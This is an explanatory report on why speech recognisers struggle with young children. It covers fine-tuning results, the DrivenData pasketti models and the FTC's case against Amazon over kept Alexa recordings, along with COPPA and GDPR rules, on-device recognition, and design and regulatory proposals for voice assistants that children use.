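Training a recogniser on children's speech almost always reduces errors, but the size of the reduction depends on the recordings used to test it. When the test recordings resemble the training recordings, errors have fallen by 12% to 72%. When the children, rooms or tasks are different, errors often fall by only about a tenth. Developers would need more recordings of young children to do better. US law lets companies collect these recordings if parents agree, but not keep them for ever, which the US government accused Amazon of doing with children's requests to Alexa.

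### Making a child sound more like an adult

One method, which predates today's large neural networks, leaves the recogniser alone and alters the child's recording. A short vocal tract raises every resonance, so the software squeezes the frequency axis to bring them back down:

adjusted frequency = original frequency / α

The factor α is the ratio of the child's resonances to an adult's. For vocal tracts of 11 and 17 cm, it is 17/11, or about 1.55. Dividing by α moves the child's first three resonances in the earlier tube example from 795, 2,386 and 3,977 Hz to 515, 1,544 and 2,574 Hz, the same as the man's.

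An assistant has no measurement of a child's vocal tract, so it has to find the scaling factor α by trial. It makes a rough transcript, rescales the recording using a range of values for α, and checks which version best fits an adult saying those words. Then it transcribes that version. The first step is the weakest because the rough transcript of a four-year-old's speech may be mostly wrong.

In Ghai and Sinha's experiment with spoken digits, this kind of correction removed about three quarters of the errors. It would probably help modern recognisers less, because they are trained on far more varied voices.

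A single scaling factor also doesn't fit real children exactly. For the four-year-old boys in Vorperian's recordings, dividing all frequencies by 1.55 would put the first formant of "ee" about 8% too low.

### Making adults sound more like children

Developers can also make adult recordings sound more like children's by stretching the frequencies, raising the pitch and slowing the speech down, then train the recogniser on the result. Adult recordings are plentiful and already have transcripts. LibriSpeech, a standard collection, contains about 1,000 hours of people reading out-of-copyright books.

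The gains have been modest. Booth, Carns and colleagues note in *Evaluating and Improving Child-Directed Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) that an earlier attempt to change the pitch of adult recordings brought no marked improvement. This fits Ghai and Sinha's finding that pitch caused far fewer errors than formants did. In 2024, Graave and colleagues trained Whisper on a mixture of children's speech, adult speech and "childrenized" speech (adult speech altered to sound like a child's). According to The Learning Agency's *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices*, the word error rate for children reading aloud fell from 25% to 20%. Because the mixture included real children's speech, the childrenized speech can account for only part of that improvement.

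Stretching a recording doesn't change what the speaker says. One LibriSpeech sentence begins "And I was born there yet I do assure you", while a typical line from a collection of children reading aloud is "A blue butterfly flew by". Raising the pitch of a narrator's voice also doesn't add features of children's speech such as saying "getti" for "spaghetti" or starting a sentence three times.

### Fine-tuning on real children

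Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. The developer runs a child's recording through a recogniser that already works for adults, compares the output with a correct transcript, and adjusts the model slightly to make the correct words more probable. The developer repeats this for every recording, usually several times. The model's earlier training already covers many general patterns of speech and language, so fine-tuning needs much less children's speech than training a model from scratch.

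Booth and colleagues measured the effect of training on children's speech. They started with a model trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and fine-tuned it on up to about eight hours of reading aloud by 76 children, nearly all aged six to eight.

| Training speech | WER on children |
|---|---|
| Adults only | 62% |
| Children only | 60% |
| Adults, then a quarter of the children's recordings | 47% |
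| Adults, then half | 40% |
| Adults, then three quarters | 34% |
| Adults, then all | 29% |

The first two hours of children's speech cut 15 percentage points from the error rate, and the last two cut 5. These error rates are now out of date, and even at the time Google's service had an error rate of only 24% on the same test. But the quick early gain is encouraging for groups of children with few recordings. Fine-tuning also made the model much less accurate with adults, which would be a nuisance in a speaker that the whole family uses.

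First-graders had a lower word error rate when the team fine-tuned on recordings of all the children (39.4%) than when it used only first-graders' recordings (42.0%). The amount of speech mattered more than an exact match in age.

Newer models make fewer errors on children's speech to begin with, and training on it still improves them. Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children*, used recordings of 8- to 11-year-olds talking to a virtual science tutor. Fine-tuning on 144 hours of these conversations cut the word error rate of the smallest English version of Whisper from 28.0% to 15.9%. The largest Whisper model, about 40 times the size, had an error rate of 17.6% without fine-tuning.

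Changing the test recordings can also lower the error rate without improving the model. Dutta and colleagues scored the models on a second, filtered test, which left out utterances of one or two words and those in which a large Whisper model got more than half the words wrong. Filtering alone lowered the untrained small model's WER from 28.0% to 18.2%, nearly as big a drop as training produced. Filtering removes faulty transcripts, but also speech from the children who are hardest to recognise and the short utterances most like a young child's requests. Dutta's team rightly treat the unfiltered figure as the main one.

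A recogniser can sometimes improve without retraining. The prompts that Gao and colleagues used to find Dutch pupils' reading mistakes also reduced the word error rate from 9.4% to 5.1%. But their method depends on knowing in advance what the child is supposed to say, which isn't possible when a four-year-old asks a voice assistant for something.

### How DrivenData built the pasketti models

The largest recent effort produced pasketti-word and pasketti-phonetic, which DrivenData built with money from the Gates Foundation.

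The team began in October 2024 by searching for existing recordings it could acquire and convert to a common format. Universities contributed some. According to the University of Arizona's *"On Top of Pasketti" Child Speech Recognition Challenge* (2026), two of the university's researchers provided their Arizona Child Acoustic Database. Much of the available speech had no usable transcripts, so between May 2025 and July 2026 DrivenData's transcribers annotated 253 hours, 164 of them sound by sound.

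DrivenData then ran an open competition to find the best training method, with $120,000 in prizes. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* records that 828 people joined the competition, which ended in April 2026. They had about 519 hours of speech to use. All three winners of the word-recognition track fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Computing power evidently did not limit them, since Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that the best solutions took one or two days to train and cost $50 to $250 in rented computing. Entrants could add recordings from elsewhere, but the winners added very few because so little well-transcribed children's speech exists.

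DrivenData simplified the winning methods and retrained the models on a wider set of recordings, including some too sensitive to share with the competitors. For pasketti-word, it used 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children, or about six minutes per child. For pasketti-phonetic, it had only 116 hours of speech with sound-by-sound transcripts, from about 1,700 children. It therefore gave the model a second task during training, writing ordinary words, which let it use 371 hours of speech with ordinary transcripts. DrivenData has published the models under a licence that lets anyone use them, including companies, but forbids certain harmful uses.

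The resulting model, pasketti-word, performs much better than earlier open models, but its error rate for three- and four-year-olds is still about three times its rate for five- to seven-year-olds.

### Do the gains reach other children?

Booth and colleagues recorded 20 further children to test whether their model had only learned the voices of the first 76. Its WER on the new children was 35%, compared with 59% for the model trained only on adults, so most of the gain carried over to new voices. However, the new children read sentences from the same list, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work at home, where the words and microphone would be different and there may be background noise such as a running tap.

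The gains look much smaller when the test recordings differ from the training recordings in more than the speakers. The table compares recognisers with and without training on children's speech. The Dutch rows compare a fine-tuned medium-sized Whisper model with a larger one that did not have the extra training.

| Test recordings | WER without training on children | WER with it | Errors removed |
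|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch schoolchildren in quiet rooms, same collection as the training speech | 16.9% | 5.5% | 67% |
| Dutch beginning readers, different and noisier collection | 77.6% | 70.4% | 9% |
| Competition's public test, Parakeet | 32.0% | 23.5% | 27% |
| Competition's noisy classrooms, Parakeet | 56.8% | 56.1% | 1% |
| US preschoolers who speak African American English | 73% | 66% | 10% |
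| US preschoolers who speak other dialects | 55% | 49% | 11% |

The Dutch figures come from Lathouwers and colleagues, and the Parakeet figures from experiments by Kotaro Watanabe, who won the competition's word track. Watanabe got better results on classroom speech after switching to Qwen3-ASR, so the Parakeet results are not conclusive about noise. But they do show that a recogniser can improve a good deal on one test of children's speech and hardly at all on another.

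The preschool figures come from *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* (Wetstone, 2026), which compared Whisper with KidWhisper, a version fine-tuned mainly on older children's speech. Both models transcribed stories told by 40 children aged three to five, half of whom spoke African American English. The children were of similar ages and did the same task, so the study is better evidence of a dialect gap than comparisons between separate studies, though the group is small. Fine-tuning barely narrowed that gap, from 18 percentage points to 17.

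The Learning Agency says tests on recordings similar to the training data can overstate a model's accuracy, because fine-tuning also teaches the model the background noise, the usual topics and the transcribers' habits. In the most impressive result it cites, Jain and colleagues (2024) reduced average WER from 39.6% to 11.1% across seven collections of children's speech, but their model had trained on part of each collection. They also found that training on one collection can help with others, so some of what a model learns applies to children in general. Measuring how much would require recordings of adults and children doing the same task in the same conditions.

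The evidence is thinnest for toddlers. DrivenData's published age groups start at three, and KidWhisper's results suggest that schoolchildren's recordings are a poor substitute for those of much younger children. Training on the right age group helps. BabAR, which was trained on everyday recordings of very young children, made about a third as many errors in recognising speech sounds as two existing systems. However, it produces a list of sounds, which would still have to be turned into a request that a smart speaker can act on.

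Fine-tuning also works in other languages. It roughly halved the WER for young readers of Bambara, and less than three hours of recordings improved the Italian tool for speech therapists. But in each case the developers had recordings in that language. Pasketti's training speech is in English, and it is unclear how much it would help a recogniser understand an Italian four-year-old.

### Why there are so few recordings of young children

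Most large collections of children's speech come from schools, because a researcher can meet hundreds of children there, get permission through one institution and give everyone the same task. Children under five are harder to reach, and they can't read sentences aloud from a screen, the easiest way to get a recording with a known text.

| Collection | Children | Age or grade | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
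| My Science Tutor (MyST) | 1,371 | Grades 3 to 5 | Talked to a virtual tutor in class |
| CSLU Kids | About 1,100 | Kindergarten to grade 10 | Said words and sentences, and talked freely |
| CMU Kids | 76 | Nearly all 6 to 8 | Read short sentences |
| JIBO Kids | 110 | Pre-kindergarten to grade 1 | Named letters and digits and talked with a robot |
| Ellis Weismer | 131 | 2½ to 5½ | Talked with an adult in a laboratory |
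| Cameron | 40 | 3 to 5 | Told stories |

The two collections that record only children under six include 171 children in total, compared with nearly 2,500 in the two largest. None of the six collections consists of requests to a smart speaker at home. The children recorded for MyST wore close-fitting microphones and held down the space bar while they spoke, so the recordings include no distant speech, and the system did not have to detect when a child had finished.

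Transcription is also slow. Only about 210 of MyST's 470 hours have transcripts, and when Dutta's team checked a random selection, they found incorrect sentences. Transcribers have to work out what a child meant to say despite unclear speech and background noise, and writing down every sound takes even longer.

Software can do some of this work. Lathouwers and colleagues had a recogniser transcribe children reading aloud and accepted a transcript only if it matched the text exactly. The method accepted transcripts for 42% of the recordings made in quiet conditions and 18% of the noisy ones, and at least 98.3% of the accepted transcripts were right. It could also suit preschoolers who repeat a sentence after an adult. But it accepts the clearest speech and leaves the difficult recordings to people, so a developer who trained only on the accepted recordings would leave out the children who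 most need help.

Even finished collections can be awkward to share. Entrants in the *Child Speech Challenge* had to create a TalkBank account, request access to the competition recordings hosted there and wait for approval, usually for a few days. This is a small obstacle for researchers, and a reasonable one because the recordings are of children.

### The recordings Amazon kept

Companies that sell voice assistants could easily solve the shortage of children's speech. If 10,000 children each made ten three-second requests a day, they would produce about 83 hours of speech daily and pass pasketti-word's 372 hours within five days. The speech would also be the right kind, since it would consist of short, genuine requests made at home.

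In 2023, the US Department of Justice filed a complaint against Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and that even when a parent did ask, Amazon failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them and improve Alexa's speech recognition.

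The FTC regarded using the recordings to train Alexa as part of the problem. The agency said that because children speak differently from adults, the recordings gave Amazon "a valuable database for training the Alexa algorithm to understand children", while harming their privacy. Samuel Levine, who then led the agency's consumer protection bureau, said the law did not allow companies to keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms."

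Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case, so no trial tested the allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court order requires Amazon to delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep them. According to the FTC's announcement, Amazon also may not create or improve any data product using voice recordings that customers have asked it to delete. In its response to the settlement, Amazon said customers can listen to and delete their recordings, or choose not to have them saved.

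In its complaint, the government called the recordings valuable, but the public announcements give no error rates with and without them, so the case does not show how much they improved Alexa. The government objected to how long Amazon kept the recordings and how it handled parents' requests. The case does not make it illegal to train on children's speech. A company that asked clearly for permission, kept recordings for a stated period and deleted them when told to would be in a different legal position.

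### What the law allows

The main US law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA. It covers commercial online services aimed at children under 13, and those whose operators know they are collecting a child's information. Under the FTC's detailed rule implementing the act, a recording of a child's voice counts as personal information, so companies generally need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it, for example through a signed form or a check of the parent's identity document.

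Applied strictly, this would have required parental consent before a child could ask a speaker for a song. In 2017, the Federal Trade Commission said it would not act against companies that used a recording only in place of written words and deleted it immediately. Next TV's *FTC Allows Kids Online Command Collection Without Parental OK* reports the agency's reason, which was that spoken commands may be a necessity for some people, "including children who have not yet learned to write".

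That policy is now a written exception in the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, whose current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

| What a company wants to do with a child's spoken request | Does it need a parent's consent? |
|---|---|
| Answer it and immediately delete the audio | No, if it collects no other personal information; it must still post a notice |
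| Keep it to improve the recogniser | Yes, and it may not keep it indefinitely |
| Pass it to another company | Yes, and separately, unless the service depends on it |
| Turn it into a voiceprint | Yes |

The exception that lets a four-year-old use an assistant without parental consent therefore doesn't let the company train on her speech. The company can do so if her parents consent, but they can later refuse further use and have the recording deleted. The company must also publish a policy stating why it keeps children's information and for how long, which would be hard to reconcile with a permanent collection. Researchers need stable test recordings to measure progress from year to year, and they still use MyST recordings that date back to 2007. The rule exempts many nonprofit organisations, which is one reason universities are better placed than companies to maintain such collections.

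The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) expanded its definition of personal information to include voiceprints, which are sets of measurements that software can use to recognise a particular speaker. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The FTC had first proposed to cover all "data derived from voice data", but dropped the phrase after critics objected that it would hamper speech-enabled apps and include data that can't identify anyone. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover a table of average vowel formants. The FTC refused to exempt voiceprints that a company never uses to identify a child, because companies might then stockpile them for later.

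The agency mainly argues that biometric identifiers can identify a child for life. This is more convincing for fingerprints than for voices. A child's vocal tract grows by half its length by adulthood and her voice deepens, so a voiceprint from age four may match the adult poorly. But a recording can also contain the child's name, a sibling's name or an argument in the next room, and these details don't change as she grows.

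The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK has its own version, also treats an identifiable child's recording as personal data. It applies to universities and charities as well as companies. Consent is one of several legal grounds for using a recording. When an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. The GDPR has no special exception for spoken requests. It gives voiceprints extra protection when an organisation uses them to identify someone, which is a narrower test than the American one. Its limits on using data for new purposes and storing it for long periods would also make it difficult for a company to quietly turn old requests into training data.

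### Donated recordings

Parents could give recordings specifically to improve speech recognition. Booth's results suggest that a few hours of recordings from a neglected group can make a visible difference. Flasterstein and colleagues think collecting or transcribing speech from younger children, certain dialects and noisy settings is probably the most direct way to improve recognition.

But families who volunteer may not be typical. A project that attracts mostly well-off parents with quiet homes would reproduce the gaps in existing collections. To check for this, the organisers have to ask about age, dialect, home language and speech disorders, and each answer makes a child easier to identify. SciPy's *Horton hears a word* (2026), a summary of Wetstone's conference talk, lists this among the trade-offs DrivenData faced. The CSLU Kids team asked about languages and physical conditions but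 left the answers out of the published collection, so other researchers can't use them to test for bias.

DrivenData's approach is to publish the model and keep the most sensitive recordings private. This gives everyone access to a better recogniser without letting strangers listen to those recordings. But outsiders can't check the private recordings for errors or train a different model on them. This seems a fair trade-off for recordings of preschoolers, provided that someone independent can test the model.

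### Synthetic speech

Adding computer-generated speech to the training data avoids the privacy problem of recording more children. Mitchell DeHaven, one of the winners of the competition's noisy-classroom prize, used the language model Claude to list single words that speech therapists use in tests. He then generated recordings of those words with a speech synthesiser and added them to the recordings of real children.

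His prize isn't evidence of how much the synthetic words contributed, because Shiqi Li won the same prize with the same underlying recogniser and without adding or altering any recordings. Synthetic speech is probably most useful for teaching a recogniser words missing from its training data, such as the names of new cartoon characters. It is less likely to teach the recogniser how a three-year-old says them. A synthesiser can only imitate a three-year-old's pronunciation and pauses convincingly if it has learned from recordings of three-year-olds, which someone has to collect first.

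### Recognition on the device

If the recogniser runs inside the speaker, a child's voice never has to leave the house. Dutta and colleagues tested this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, small computer. Their small Whisper model, which had a WER of 15.9% on schoolchildren, transcribed a nine-second clip in about three and a half seconds. A larger version was slightly more accurate, at 13.0%, but took about 17 seconds and made the processor so hot that it slowed down. A compressed version of the small model needed less computation, but its WER rose to 19.3%.

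The speed test used only three recordings, and the accuracy figure comes from 8- to 11-year-olds with good microphones. Still, the results show that a private recogniser for children doesn't need expensive hardware. Recognisers are also getting smaller. *Whistle* (Mroz and Ndubuaku, 2026) describes one for seven languages that fits into 16.9 megabytes and runs on an ordinary processor. It may be less well suited to small children, because it analyses only frequencies between 250 and 3,500 Hz, a range that includes the man's first three resonances in the tube example but only the child's first two.

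Recognizing speech on the device protects a child's voice better than it protects the content of her request. To play the duck song, for example, the speaker still has to send the title to a music service, though it doesn't have to send the recording.

A speaker that deletes everything it hears also supplies no training data. Its maker cannot learn that it keeps mishearing "duck" as "truck" unless some families choose to send in those recordings. The Raspberry Pi model works because schools let researchers record more than a thousand children over 13 years.

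## What should designers change, and who is responsible?

Better speech recognisers need recordings that are slow to collect. Designers can act sooner by changing what an assistant does when its recognition of a child's speech is uncertain.

### The duck request, redesigned

Suppose the four-year-old from the first example says "play the song about the yellow", pauses for a second and a half, and adds "duck". A better assistant keeps listening through the pause. It has recognised everything except the last word, so it asks, "A song about a yellow what?" She repeats "duck", but the recogniser still can't distinguish "duck" from "truck". It asks, "The bird that quacks, or the truck with wheels?" and, if it has a screen, shows a picture of each. She taps the duck. The assistant says it will play the duck song, gives her a moment to object, and plays it.

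| Change | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait longer | The device cuts the child off in mid-sentence | Slower replies, and more background talk in the recording |
| Repeat the part it understood | The child doesn't know which word went wrong | An extra turn, with another chance to mishear |
| Offer two choices | The child can't say the word clearly or think of another | Neither choice may be right |
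| Confirm before acting | The assistant acts on a wrong guess | A delay even when the guess was right, and a child may say yes to a wrong one |

When an assistant asks a child what they meant, it should offer choices that sound quite different, such as "quacks" or "wheels". "Duck or truck?" would make the recogniser separate the same two words it has just confused. Letting the child tap a picture avoids the recogniser altogether.

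Waiting longer adds a little time to every request but saves a lot on a few. If the assistant waits t seconds longer each time, and each cut-off delays the family by T seconds, the longer wait saves time overall when it prevents a cut-off in more than t/T of all requests. iPhone Life's *How to Change Siri Voice Response Time* estimates that Siri waits about two seconds by default and four at its longest setting. If a cut-off delays the family by 30 seconds, those two extra seconds save time overall when they prevent a cut-off in more than 2/30, or about 7%, of requests. The longer wait may well prevent that many cut-offs for a hesitant four-year-old, but probably not for her parents, so the wait should ideally depend on who is speaking.

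Similar arithmetic applies to confirmation. An assistant should ask first when:

(1 − c) × W > A

Here c is the probability that the assistant's guess is right, W is the loss from acting on a wrong guess and A is the loss from asking. If a wrong song wastes 20 seconds and a question takes 5, the assistant should ask whenever c is below 75%. For a purchase or a message to a relative, W is so large that the assistant should nearly always ask.

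In her article for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Beneteau proposed that Alexa should repeat what it understood and ask whether that is right whenever its confidence is below 60%. This single threshold is simple, but it treats playing the wrong song as seriously as making the wrong purchase. Any threshold also depends on the assistant's estimate of its own accuracy. A recogniser trained on adult speech may assign 95% confidence to "truck" when a child said something else, and the assistant would then not ask. Developers would need to use recordings of young children to check how often the recogniser is right at each confidence level.

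### Which remedies have researchers tested?

*Speech interface reformulations and voice assistant personification preferences of children and parents* (Yuan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 87 children and 27 adults who used three speech interfaces simulated by a hidden person, a method called "Wizard of Oz". To get an answer, participants had to reword their question or split it into parts. Many children and some adults needed help to find a version that worked.

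Co-author Svetlana Yarosh gives more detail about the project in *Of Children and Artificial Intelligence Agents*, on her website. The children, aged 5 to 12, took part at the Minnesota State Fair. Most repeated the question louder or swapped in synonyms. They took a few tries to find a strategy that worked, and many of the younger ones couldn't find one without an adult. Speaking louder could not have helped, because the obstacle was the form of the question.

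Yarosh blames the lack of clues from current assistants, but the experiment did not test better clues. The three interfaces differed in whether they had a name and called themselves "I", and whether they used the participant's name. Children generally preferred an interface with a personality. Yuan and colleagues report that only the younger children preferred to hear their own names, and Yarosh reports that some children found it "creepy" if the device knew their name and age. A friendlier voice may therefore please children without helping them repair a failed request.

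There is more direct evidence for touch. In *Getting acquainted*, a robot asked children about themselves, and they could pick an answer by touch if it did not recognise their speech. Children answered 98% of the closed questions and 88% of the open ones. They also answered 99% of the questions that sounded open but had a limited set of answers the robot could handle. Only 5% of their answers to these fell outside the set. When that happened, the robot usually did not recognise the answer, and the child chose a different one by touch. The conversation could continue, but the robot had not recorded the child's first answer. A child choosing between pictures of a truck and a train might likewise settle for one of them, so the screen should also offer "something else".

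A 2021 paper by Ying Xu and her co-authors cites research on a storytelling app in which children who had not answered a question often answered an easier, rephrased version. The app also interpreted more answers correctly when its follow-up question limited the possible replies. In a related experiment, the app's guided conversation supported children's understanding of a story as well as an adult reading partner did.

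The evidence for having the assistant repeat what it understood is more anecdotal. *Tinker Tales* (2026) describes a system that makes up stories with children as they talk and scan physical pieces. When the recogniser turned one child's "Lion" into "It a lying", the system asked, "Lion is a liar?" The child replied that Lion was friendly and funny. After the system worked soda into the story, another child objected, "I didn't say soda." Both children could correct the mistake because they heard it. These examples don't show how often children let such mistakes pass, or whether a three-year-old would notice them.

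Other proposals come from watching existing products fail. Alexis Hiniker, a co-author of the study of the silent duck game, suggested to the University of Washington that a speaker that catches only part of "play Wheels on the Bus" could ask "Play what?" or supply part of the title. Beneteau wants Alexa to give useful clues in at least 90% of breakdowns, such as saying that a request was too long. Figueiredo also calls for clearer cues, and for assistants that can interpret gestures and facial expressions. These ideas are sensible, but none of the three researchers reports testing them with children.

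Beneteau also suggests that Alexa identify young children by their pitch, sentence length and word choice. It could then avoid jokes like the ones it told a four-year-old in her study, who kept asking for them for four weeks but could not explain why they were funny. Pitch alone would be unreliable. The measurements by Tavares and her co-authors imply that about 40% of four- and five-year-old girls have a pitch within or below the usual range for women, if children's pitch is normally distributed.

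### Easier to recognise, but less to say

Questions with a few fixed answers help a recogniser, but they give a child less practice in talking. In *Are Current Voice Interfaces Designed to Support Children's Language Development?*, Xu, Branham and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in 143 apps for preschoolers, 101 on Alexa and 42 on Google Assistant. In early 2020, two adults played through each app, giving relevant answers, off-topic answers and silence, and recorded how it responded.

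| What the app did | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| Asked questions that restricted the answer, such as a choice of two or three options | 81% |
| Asked open questions | 19% |
| Gave feedback that fitted the answer | 77% |
| Added information to the answer | 52% |
| Encouraged a user who stayed silent | 62% |
| Reworded the question or gave help after an unsuitable answer | 31% |

The apps that asked open questions were less likely to respond to what the user had said. One asked about hobbies and answered every reply with "Really, that sounds like a lot of fun!" After a failed answer, most of the apps repeated the question in the same words. A quiz app treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer and told the user to try again.

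The app Language Tutor asked users to repeat sentences such as "There were many cars in the street" and kept repeating the sentence until the user's version matched. A young child could get stuck even if she said every word correctly. DrivenData's recogniser had a word error rate of 31% for ages three and four. At that rate, the rough formula used earlier gives a 7% chance of a perfect transcript for a seven-word sentence, so she would need about 13 attempts on average.

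The testers were adults, so they would not have run into that problem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that children's pronunciation and grammar might change how the apps perform. The study also measured the apps' design rather than what children learned from them. It predates assistants built on large language models, which can respond to far more kinds of answer.

Xu's team recommends starting with an open question and narrowing it only if the child's answer causes trouble. For the duck request, the assistant could first ask "A song about a yellow what?", so the child can use her own words, and offer the two choices only if that fails. The researchers also warn that blunt prompts such as "Try again" may intimidate a hesitant child, and suggest a friendlier line such as "I am so curious about what your answer is".

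### What makers offer now

Amazon and Google both offer children's settings, which mostly control content and access. Amazon's *Create an Alexa Voice ID for Your Child* explains how parents can teach Alexa to recognise a child's voice and give "kid-friendly" responses. A voice ID helps Alexa identify who is speaking, which is a different task from transcribing speech. Amazon's Kids+ service offers children music, games, jokes and calls to approved contacts, and parents can set time limits and monitor use. Amazon's *About the New Explore with Alexa* describes guided conversations on almost any topic, for families with Alexa+ and either a child's voice ID or a device in Kids Mode.

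Google lets parents limit its Assistant to basic requests and family-friendly answers, but warns that a child may be able to get restricted content if parents remove the child's voice profile. Some of the protection therefore depends on the device recognizing that a child is speaking, and it could also fail if the device doesn't match the child's voice to the profile.

To retrain the profile, the child has to read a few phrases aloud, so a child who cannot read needs an adult's help. Google suggests that parents whisper the phrases to children who need help with reading, far enough from the microphone that the device doesn't learn the parent's voice instead.

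Amazon and Apple list the settings most relevant to the redesigned duck request under accessibility. Amazon's *Turn Adaptive Listening On or Off* describes a mode that gives people more time to finish speaking but may slow the conversation. Amazon's *What Speech Accessibility Options are Available for Echo Devices with a Screen?* describes Tap to Alexa, which lets people use touch on those devices. Apple lets users choose between three waiting times for Siri. Parents who look only at the children's settings may never find these options. Adaptive Listening also applies to a whole device, so everyone who uses the speaker has to wait longer.

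The help pages for Amazon's and Google's children's features don't give recognition accuracy by age. Such figures are feasible, since DrivenData publishes them for its recognisers. Without them, parents can compare two speakers' filters and prices but not how well each recognises a four-year-old's speech.

### Who should do the work?

Makers are the obvious candidates for responsibility, because they invite the whole household to use their products. When Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan in October 2026, its regional manager Gianmaria Visconti said that everyone in the home should be able to benefit from AI, and that children could get homework help just by speaking (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). Parents can add children as young as two to the children's Echo, according to ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*. Amazon (2023) reported that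 children ask Alexa more than 25 million questions a month. Hiniker argues that developers who sell a "whole-home" assistant should design it for the whole family.

Recordings of young children are scarce, and privacy law limits how makers can collect more, which excuses some recognition errors. Makers are still responsible if their device never asks a clarifying question such as "A yellow what?", which requires no new recordings, or if they never test the product with the age groups they sell it to.

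Parents are better than any recogniser at understanding their child's speech, and they decide whether to have a speaker at all. Google requires a parent to switch on its Gemini apps for a child under 13, and it sent an email asking parents to help their children "think critically" about Gemini's answers (9to5Google, *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link*, 2025). Many parents seem content with this role. In a survey of 140 parents who owned an Echo, 90% felt that Amazon's children's service gave them enough control (Yang, Fan and colleagues, *Towards Usable Parental Control for Voice Assistants*, 2023).

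However, only half of those parents had used the parental controls, and 35% hadn't used them because they didn't know about them. When Yang and colleagues asked what parents did about unsuitable music besides using the filter, 63% said they did nothing and 30% said they stayed with the child. Parental controls also can't make a recogniser identify "duck" correctly, so a parent would still have to step in after each failure.

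Some people expect children to learn how to talk to machines. People of all ages adapt their speech to their listener, and learning to do so is useful. Common phrasings worked better with Alexa in the study by Kim and colleagues, so a six-year-old who learns to say "set an alarm for ten" can use that phrase again.

This is reasonable to ask of a six-year-old who can already say the words clearly, but a three-year-old has far less control over how she sounds. Some of the phrases are also specific to one product, such as the exact "go to sleep" that the toys in the study by Dangol and colleagues required. Figueiredo interprets children's louder, slower repetitions as a sign that they already take responsibility for an assistant's failures. Repetition alone is weak evidence of that, but making children responsible for being understood is unlikely to reduce self-blame. Earlier studies that Kim's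 team reviewed recommend that assistants "shoulder more of this repair burden". This is fairer to children who cannot yet read, because each child can change her speech only a little, while the maker can change the product for every family at once.

The case for regulation is that makers have little commercial reason to improve if parents can't see which product understands young children. But a legal limit on error rates could backfire, because the cheapest way to comply might be to bar children under five, who would then lose their only way to search.

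### Do children's design codes cover poor performance?

Codes and guidance on children's digital rights deal mainly with privacy, safety and content. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office issued in 2020, sets 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Companies must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration, collect as little data as possible and make high privacy the default. One standard covers connected toys and devices. The code also takes account of children who cannot read, recommending audio or video prompts when children up to age five try to change a privacy setting.

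The UK code does not require voice assistants to recognise those children's speech. It covers personal data, so it applies to recognition errors mainly through the general legal duty to keep such data accurate. A parent might use that duty to challenge a stored reading score that includes the software's mistakes, but it would be of little use when a speaker plays the wrong song.

General Comment No. 25 (2021), from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, explains how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies to digital technology. The committee asks governments to ensure that all children have equal and effective access to this technology in ways that are meaningful to them. It also warns that automated processes can discriminate if they rely on biased or partial data, and says companies should consider children's views when they develop products. A voice service that works for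 adults but fails four-year-olds seems inconsistent with these principles. However, the comment sets no accuracy standard, and a family can't use it to make a company fix a speaker.

UNICEF's guidance on AI and children comes closest to covering poor performance. In the 2021 version, UNICEF asked developers to include a diversity of children in their data and to try to remove bias against children. Both requests apply quite well to a recogniser trained on adults. The third version, from December 2025, keeps fairness and inclusion among its requirements, alongside safety and privacy. The guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it.

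None of the three sets a maximum error rate or requires makers to publish accuracy by age. A modest rule could require any company that offers profiles for young children to test its assistant with children of those ages and publish the results, including how often the children succeed without an adult's help. The rule would not force a company to exclude anyone, and parents of a three-year-old could check the figures before buying.
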